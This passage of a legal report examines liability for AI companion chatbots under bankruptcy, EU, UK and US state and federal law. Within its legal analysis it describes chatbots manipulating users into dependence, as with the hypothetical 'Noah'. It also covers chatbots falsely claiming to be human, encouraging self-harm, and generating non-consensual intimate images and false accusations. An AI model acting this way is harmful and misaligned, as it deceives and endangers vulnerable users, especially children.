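Character Technologies then put its assets up for auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement of 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to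 Sell Troves of Child Data* that the buyer is a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won its licence and "certain Company claims", presumably rights to sue other people, for $20 million. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

When a bankrupt company sells a character, bankruptcy law usually prevents people the character has injured from suing the buyer. Character Technologies sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, creditors can seek payment from the sale proceeds but not from the buyer. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware allowed American Airlines to buy TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims.

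The original $10 million contract with the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closed, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. If the final order includes that finding, a family whose child was harmed in September 2026 could probably claim only against the bankrupt company and its insurers. The buyer would still be responsible for what the characters say after it takes over, even to a user whose conversation began years earlier.

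Such an order may not bar claims by people who do not yet know they have them. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York let some car owners sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite an order from the 2009 bankruptcy sale. The old company knew or should have known about the defect but had not notified the owners, so barring their claims would have denied them a fair hearing. Parents who discover old conversations on a child's phone next year could make a similar argument. They would also need the records, which the bankrupt company would have to preserve because accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer.

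A company's bankruptcy does not generally protect anyone else. The pause on lawsuits normally covers only the bankrupt company, although a judge may extend it to a co-defendant whom the company has promised to indemnify. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan could not free the Sackler family, who had owned the drug company, from opioid claims without the claimants' consent. If Character.AI went bankrupt, its plan could not free Google or the startup's founders from claims without that consent either.

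### Dividing a $10 million loss

A hypothetical case shows why the other companies matter. A user suffers $10 million of harm from a companion chatbot and sues. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer, 25% to the developer, 5% to a studio that licensed the character and helped design the persona, and 10% to the user. The deployer is insolvent and has only $1 million of insurance.

In some states, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer then owes $2.5 million and the studio $500,000. The deployer owes $6 million, but its insurer pays only $1 million, so the user collects $4 million in total.

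If the defendants are jointly liable, the user can collect the full $9 million left after subtracting the user's own share. The insurer pays $1 million, which leaves $5 million of the deployer's share unpaid. If the solvent companies split this in proportion to their fault, 25 to 5, the developer pays about $4.2 million more and the studio about $800,000 more.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law, would also make the user bear part of the shortfall. The split would then be 25 to 5 to 10, and the user would give up $1.25 million.

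| Rule | Deployer's insurer pays | Developer pays | Studio pays | User collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its share | $1m | $2.5m | $0.5m | $4m |
| Joint liability, with the companies splitting the shortfall | $1m | About $6.7m | About $1.3m | $9m |
| Joint liability, with the user sharing the shortfall | $1m | About $5.6m | About $1.1m | $7.75m |

In negligence cases, Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. It also lets defendants ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit. If a case like *Garcia* went to trial there now, Google could blame the bankrupt startup, and any fault the jury shifted from Google to the startup would probably reduce what the family collected.

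California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain or grief. Its appeals courts have made an exception under which companies that supplied the same defective product can be jointly liable for all of these losses. This gives claimants another reason to argue that a chatbot is a product, because a solvent developer might then have to cover all of a bankrupt deployer's share.

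Suppose the deployer in the example had promised to indemnify the developer for the $6.7 million. If the bankruptcy paid ordinary creditors 10 cents on the dollar, the promise would be worth about $670,000. It might be worth nothing, because federal bankruptcy law disallows some reimbursement claims by companies that share liability with the bankrupt company and have not yet paid the victim. A developer or studio has good reason to check a deployer's insurance before signing, because joint liability can leave it owing most of the damages. If the developer also went bankrupt and could pay nothing, the studio, with 5% of the fault, could owe the remaining $8 million.

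## What does European law require, and whom does it make liable?

In the European Union, the AI Act governs what a persona may do, and regulators enforce it mainly with fines. An injured person who wants compensation has to rely instead on product liability, data protection or the national law of one of the 27 member states. Companies have a right to free expression in Europe too, but courts weigh it against other people's rights, so it is a weaker defence than the First Amendment. Criminal law is mostly national, and prosecutors face the same difficulty in finding a human with a guilty mind.

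### Providers and deployers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added some rules and delayed others. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

The Act uses "deployer" differently than earlier sections of this report do. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name or trademark, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The company that offers a persona to the public is therefore usually a provider.

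| Role | Usual position under the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Meta, for Llama |
| Deployer | Provider of an AI system | Character Technologies, for Character.AI |
| Persona author | None for a hobbyist; possibly a deployer if the character earns money | A user who writes a vampire character |
| Organisation that uses another company's chatbot | Deployer | A school that gives its pupils Gemini |
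| Private user | None | A teenager talking to a companion |

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that an activity is professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit. Under that test, an author who charges a monthly fee for a character could be a deployer, but one who publishes it for fun would not be.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that offers an AI system in the EU, even if the company is based in the United States. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU.

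### Rebranding or altering a system

Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system someone else built if the company puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if the company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. DATUREX's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* calls this a critical rule for resellers and companies that fine-tune models.

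But the rule covers only high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and most companion chatbots are not high-risk. One exception is a companion that infers emotions from biometric data, such as sadness from a user's voice. Interpreting only the user's words does not make a persona high-risk.

If a start-up bought such a voice companion and sold it under the name Luna, the start-up would replace the original company as its provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original company would still have to hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known failures and give the start-up access for testing. These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus delayed the rules for this kind of high-risk system by 16 months.

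For an ordinary companion chatbot, only the general definition of a provider matters. A company that commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own name is clearly a provider. A company that puts its logo on a finished chatbot may not be one, because it arguably did not have the system developed.

Commission guidance from 2025 suggests that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Character Technologies' further training of open models probably used far less than that. If so, it would still have been the provider of the Character.AI system, but not of the underlying models.

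### When is a companion manipulative?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these bans, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

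Noah, a hypothetical AI companion, says he cannot cope alone whenever a 30-year-old user tries to log off. Over several months the user stops seeing friends, quits a job to spend more time with Noah and becomes suicidal. A regulator would have to establish each element of the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act.

The first element is that someone placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it. Noah's company did so when it released the app.

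The system must also use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. According to the European Commission, a system can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intended the manipulation. It may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human reviewers rated them more highly. Noah's pleas could therefore qualify even if nobody at the company wrote or wanted them. The company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken appropriate precautions. In the United States, the lack of human intent is the main obstacle to prosecuting companies for a persona's words.

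Next, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Giving up a job might be enough, but staying online for another five minutes hardly would be. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but they can also consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it may be when an AI companion retains months of a user's personal disclosures.

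Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines' examples include a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a companion app whose human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

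The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a separate condition. A company is not responsible for outside events it could not foresee or control. It could argue that a bereavement caused the user's depression, much as OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. That argument would be weaker if the user had told Noah about the bereavement and Noah had used it to keep the conversation going.

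The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A persona does not break the law merely by being charming or openly trying to persuade. The bans also usually do not cover false statements that a model produces by accident, if the company has warned users and added suitable safeguards.

### Exploiting vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may be less able to protect themselves.

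Loneliness alone does not make a user qualify as vulnerable, because the Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely. If Noah's user is a healthy adult who has just moved to a new city, the regulator has to rely on the ban on manipulation instead. A user with a long-term mental illness may qualify because the illness may count as a disability, and a 14-year-old user qualifies because of age.

The Commission's examples involving children closely resemble the allegations in *Garcia*. One is a system that simulates human emotions in a way that creates an unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long a child spends with it. This could make the child more anxious and dependent and harm their social development. The guidelines distinguish such systems from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged, but leave the boundary to be decided case by case. A daily reminder to practise Spanish is probably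 legitimate, while a character that tells a child it will be heartbroken if she goes to bed probably is not, if it is likely to cause serious harm.

### Sexual images and voices

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

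A company breaks these bans if it offers a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system foreseeably and repeatably does so without significant technical modification, and the company has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. This second test fits the dispute over Grok's images better than Section 230 does. A regulator would have to decide whether undressing people was a foreseeable result and whether xAI had done enough to stop it, but not whether Grok or the user created a picture. The ban could not apply to the images from the winter of 2025–26, but it would apply if the problem returned.

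The ban may also affect voice personas. According to the law's preamble, realism concerns the credible depiction of a person's face, voice or body. A companion that performs an explicit sexual scene in an actor's cloned voice could therefore break the ban unless the actor had consented to that use. A general licence to use the voice would probably not be enough, because the consent must be specific. Neither ban covers ordinary sexual text.

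The law also prohibits deployers from using a system to make such material. People acting privately are not normally deployers, but under the Commission's guidelines, criminal activity cannot count as purely personal. Someone who makes an intimate picture of a former partner may therefore have broken the AI Act too, if making the picture is a crime under national law.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

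Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty applies when an AI system communicates directly with a person in a genuine two-way exchange, as almost every persona does. The notice must be clear and appear from the start of the first interaction.

A company can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants authorities to apply this exception narrowly. Someone who opens an app called "AI Friend" probably knows they will be talking to an AI, but that may not be clear from a text message signed "Emma". Under the Act's preamble, companies should take children's age into account if a system is also meant for them.

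The rule is less clear about a persona that later denies being an AI. Some of Replika's users thought they were talking to employees after the chatbot claimed to be human. A notice on the first screen probably no longer keeps people properly informed once the persona contradicts it, though a company could argue that the notice was enough. A persistent denial might also be a deceptive technique under Article 5. The Commission accepts that deception can sometimes remain harmful despite a notice.

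Disclosure helps people who might mistake a persona for a human, but it does much less for a teenager who has fallen in love with a character they know is artificial.

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, sound and pictures. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must label deepfakes, such as a realistic video of a celebrity saying something they never said.

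### Fines for companies, but no damages for users

The maximum fine is the fixed amount or the share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duty to disclose AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duty to mark AI-generated output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
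| Bans on intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Most duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Most duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A companion company with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined up to €2.8 million for breaking Article 5. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.4 billion.

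The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into platforms that the EU has designated as very large, such as X. ChatGPT and Grok therefore fall under the AI Office, while a small companion app that runs on another company's model usually falls under a national authority.

Anyone can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach of the AI Act, but the Act gives victims no general right to damages. When the AI Office fines a company, the money goes into the EU's budget. The European Commission says the Act's bans do not affect any liability a company may have under other European or national laws.

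The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, since a national court may treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively. They can ask a court to stop the breach, but a claim for compensation needs a basis in another law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

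Directive 2024/2853 on defective products may be the most important of those other laws. Unlike the AI Act, which applies directly, the directive requires each member state to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025.

If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

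Under the directive, software is a product, including AI software that people use over the internet, so OpenAI could not escape strict liability in Europe by calling ChatGPT a service. Whether such software is a product is still disputed in American courts. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and it excludes the content of e-books and media files.

The distinction between information and software could matter as much for personas as *Winter*, the American case about the mushroom encyclopedia. In *KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's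 advice is also just information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. This reply is stronger when the system ignored clear signs of danger than when it gave one wrong answer to a factual question.

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Diagnosed depression could qualify, but ordinary heartbreak after a company deletes an AI companion would not. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has to use another law.

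The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Suppose a companion app launched in 2025 injures a user in January 2027. The old rules, which do not clearly cover software, would normally still apply. But a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the change, even if the change is a software update. If the company had replaced the app's model on 15 December 2026, the user could argue that the new rules applied. A small correction to a filter would probably not have that effect.

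### Easier proof and more defendants

A claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning. A company that controls its software after release can also be liable for harmful updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates.

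The directive makes this easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A family could argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a rule, since the Commission says it follows a product-safety logic. No court appears to have decided this.

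The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. This could help a family that cannot explain why a model encouraged their son to kill himself. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that he had decided to die before he downloaded the app.

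Claimants can sue several companies:

- **The manufacturer:** This is usually the company that offers the persona, or another company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product.
- **The maker of a defective component:** A developer can be liable if its model was integrated with its maker's or the app manufacturer's control over that component and made the app defective.
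- **A company that substantially modifies the product:** It counts as a manufacturer if it then supplies the modified version.
- **An importer or authorised representative in the EU:** This gives victims someone to sue when the manufacturer is in America or China.
- **A distributor or online marketplace:** An app store might be liable in some cases if it failed to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked.

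Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so a victim could recover full compensation from a solvent developer whose defective model contributed to the harm. A contract with the user cannot exclude this liability. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a hobbyist who publishes a small model but may not cover a large company that releases model weights to promote its other services.

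Licensors have more reason to be careful in Europe than in most of the United States. In *Fennia v. Philips* (2022), a coffee machine made by a Philips subsidiary caused a fire in Finland. The Court of Justice held that a company could be liable as the producer of a product it hadn't made if it had put its trademark on the product or allowed someone else to. A film studio whose brand appears on a companion app could face the same argument. The studio would have a stronger defense if it had licensed only one of the app's many characters, because users would be less likely to think that it had made the software.

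In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for negligence claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Negligence claims therefore remain subject to 27 different sets of national rules. This matters most for people with purely economic losses or damaged reputations, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover those harms.

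### Can a company say that it only hosted the words?

The Digital Services Act gives online services a defence similar to Section 230 but narrower. Under Article 6, a company that stores information provided by a user is not liable for it unless the company knows the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to it. The AI Act leaves this defence unchanged.

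The defence should not cover words that a company's own model wrote, because it applies to information "provided by a recipient of the service". The Digital Services Act's preamble confirms that it does not cover information that comes from the service itself. A company could argue that the user's prompt provided the information, but if the prompt contained nothing illegal, that argument is as weak here as it is under Section 230.

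In the earlier example, a pupil writes a character based on a teacher, Mr Hale, and falsely claims in its description that he stole from the school. Under European law, Character.AI would have a good defence for hosting the description until it learned of the lie. If Hale sent a clear complaint and the company did nothing, it would lose that defence, whereas Section 230 would probably still protect it in the United States. The European defence would not apply if the company's own model made up a claim that Hale had assaulted someone.

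Data protection law may narrow the defence further. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an advertisement that an unknown person posted on a Romanian website falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the website's operator could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A site that hosts characters based on real people could face similar claims, at least where a character's description contains sensitive information, such as details of the real person's sex life.

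The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for financial and emotional harm if a company unlawfully processes their personal data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR because the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. The case concerned how Luka handled data, not what Replika said.

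### Two German rulings

German courts have treated a company's automated statements as its own. In 2024, the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business information service whose software had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The service argued that the process was automatic, but the court held the service directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software.

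The regional court in Hamburg applied similar reasoning to a chatbot on 23 September 2025. Grok had falsely claimed on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court granted Campact an injunction against xAI, holding that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. xAI faced a fine of up to €250,000 if it repeated the claim.

The contrast with *Walters v. OpenAI* is partly due to the remedy. Mark Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. German law also usually requires proof of fault for damages, but not for an injunction against a false statement of fact. The Hamburg ruling was also a preliminary decision by a lower court about a public post. A company could argue that nobody would mistake a persona's words in a private role-play for the company's own statement. That argument is reasonable for a fictional character's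 opinions but weak if the persona makes a believable accusation against a real person.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has left the EU, and neither the AI Act nor the new Product Liability Directive is part of its law. Its main law on harmful online content is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

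Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the UK's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. The Act applies to services where users can share chatbots or AI-generated content with one another, so it covers a character-sharing site such as Character.AI. It also applies to AI tools that search several websites and to services that generate pornography. A companion chatbot that only talks privately with one user may fall outside all of these categories.

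The gap became a practical problem during the Grok scandal. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of the way the Act treats chatbots. The following month, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. It proposed to use the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers amend the Act by regulations, so companies' exact duties would depend on those regulations. Rules on illegal content would not necessarily stop a persona from making a lonely adult dependent on it, because that is usually legal.

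Section 184 of the Online Safety Act makes it a crime to encourage or assist serious self-harm, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence can be committed even if no one is hurt and the offender had no particular victim in mind, so it could cover someone who writes a persona to persuade users to injure themselves. But the offender must intend to encourage or assist the self-harm, so a company whose model did so unexpectedly would be very hard to convict. The same problem of missing intent arose in *R v Chail*, where prosecutors charged only the user.

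Victims seeking compensation in the UK still depend mainly on negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether software that people use over the internet counts as goods.

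## What have US lawmakers and attorneys general added?

Most speech offences require intent, which is hard to prove against a company that runs a companion chatbot. A legislature can avoid that problem by requiring a safeguard and penalising companies that lack it. If a law requires a suicide protocol, for example, a claimant can win by showing that the company had none and that someone was injured as a result.

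California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming their AI but gives them no new duties. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature found "few meaningful safeguards" on companion chatbots and presented another bill, SB 243, as a way to fill the gap. Other states followed, while attorneys general have used much older laws that prohibit misleading consumers.

### SB 243, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to an "operator", anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California (full text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that this covers more than developers. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model is an operator. A developer that only supplies the model probably isn't one, and neither is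 a teenager who writes a character for the platform.

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might also cover a "study buddy" on a learning site that encourages pupils and keeps up a dialogue with them.

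An operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. The operator need not notify an adult who knows that the character is artificial.

The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Without one, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users. But the law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which might have satisfied the referral requirement even if its other replies were as harmful as his parents allege.

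SB 243 gives operators three more duties toward users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI. They must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A written role-play in which a character describes sex with a 14-year-old arguably breaks neither part of this last rule. Because all three duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, companies have a reason not to find out their users' ages.

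From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), late amendments significantly narrowed the bill and removed a requirement for independent audits.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum helps people whose injuries are hard to value in money, and it makes class actions attractive. If 50,000 users each proved one violation that injured them, they could claim $50 million. But the law has no rule for counting violations. A company that sent a known minor no reminders during a ten-hour session might have committed three violations or one.

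Families can also use SB 243 in an ordinary negligence case, by arguing that a court should presume a company was negligent if it broke a safety law. They still have to prove that the breach caused the harm. Unlike section 401 of the Penal Code, SB 243's suicide-protocol clause doesn't contain the word "deliberately". The Raines cannot use the law because Adam died before it existed.

### Adam's Law

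California went much further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* reported that it had passed the state senate by 39 votes to none and the assembly by 64 to 4.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) removes operators' reason to avoid finding out users' ages. An operator must either determine each user's age, mainly from a signal that the phone's operating system or app store sends, or give everyone the protections meant for children. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must switch off long-term memory and push notifications for them by default. It must also limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change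 these settings.

The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, engaging in obscene conversation, expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging the child from taking breaks. The same duty applies to claims to be conscious and flattery "disproportionate to the context". These categories would cover most of what Megan Garcia alleged about the Daenerys character.

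The text requires an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher described this as a requirement to alert parents, but the text allows either response. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families could then obtain evidence that might otherwise have disappeared.

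SB 1119 imposes many more duties than SB 243. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on output, but can recover only actual damages, without SB 243's $1,000 minimum. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

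SB 1119 also leaves a six-month gap, perhaps by accident. It deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors without setting a later date, so they should end on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. The replacements do not start until July. Until then, California will have no specific rule requiring break reminders or limiting sexual content for children on these services, although the suicide-protocol rule and ordinary negligence law will still apply.

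### New York and the other states

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. Operators must have a suicide protocol under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). They must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. Adults and children must both get these notices, even when the character is obviously artificial. But the law does not expressly let users sue, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

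A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits 12 categories of "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to minors. Among these features, the law firm Fox Rothschild lists output that suggests the AI is human, implies a relationship with the user, presents something as the AI's personal opinion or flatters the user. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must use several methods to check ages and then delete the data.

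As introduced, the bill also targeted output suggesting that the chatbot was a fictional character, according to its sponsor's announcement on the New York State Senate website. That would have barred most personas from talking to children. An early version also let users sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said this would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". Accounts of the signed law mention only suits by the attorney general.

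LaCasse reported that twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). IAPP's *A View From DC* explains that Washington bans "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, which include mimicking a romantic partnership and soliciting purchases by presenting them as necessary to maintain the relationship. Reviewers of Replika complained of a similar sales technique.

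| Law | Main duties | Who can sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | AI notice, suicide protocol, and extra duties towards known minors until 2027 | Anyone injured | Court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 (mostly July 2027) | Age checks, risk assessments, time limits, and limits on output to children | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation; actual damages for the child |
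| New York's first law (November 2025) | Regular AI notices and suicide protocol | Attorney general | Court order; up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's second law (January 2027) | Age checks and no "unsafe" features for minors | Attorney general | Court order; up to $25,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | AI notice, suicide protocol and annual reports | Anyone injured | Court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
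| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | AI notices, suicide protocol, and no manipulative techniques with minors | Attorney general; injured individuals | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

California, Oregon and Washington allow private suits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, but Washington's may offer little to a bereaved family. The state's Consumer Protection Act compensates injuries to "business or property", which the state Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) excludes personal injuries. Parents could probably recover a child's subscription fees under the act but would need a negligence or product claim for the child's death.

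Idaho and Nebraska passed closely related laws that take effect on 1 July 2027. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that bills on AI companions were advancing in both Republican and Democratic states, with broadly similar rules on disclosure, sexual content and crisis referrals.

### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act would create new federal crimes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence.

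The existing enticement law punishes persuading a child. The GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a certain kind of chatbot, so prosecutors could much more easily convict a manager who knowingly left a dangerous character running, even if the manager had not seen any particular conversation.

As introduced, the bill covered companies that acted knowingly or with reckless disregard of the risk. A summary of the committee's bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) refers to companies that "knowingly make available" such companions to minors. If the final wording required knowledge, a company that suspected a problem and avoided looking for it would have a better defence.

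The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, as Bloomberg Government reported. It would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Claimants would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury. Companies could still raise a First Amendment defense, which Congress cannot override by statute.

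Other bills would limit or repeal Section 230. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed to end its protection of services against claims involving their "use or provision" of generative AI. Since Section 230 probably doesn't cover words that a company's own model composed, the bill would mainly save the family in a case like *Raine* from having to argue that point. It could change the result where a user wrote the harmful part, for example if a platform used AI to translate somebody's libellous post. Critics could fairly say that a platform should not lose its protection for an accurate translation. In December 2025, Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would repeal Section 230 entirely two years after enactment.

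None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Federal attempts to override state law

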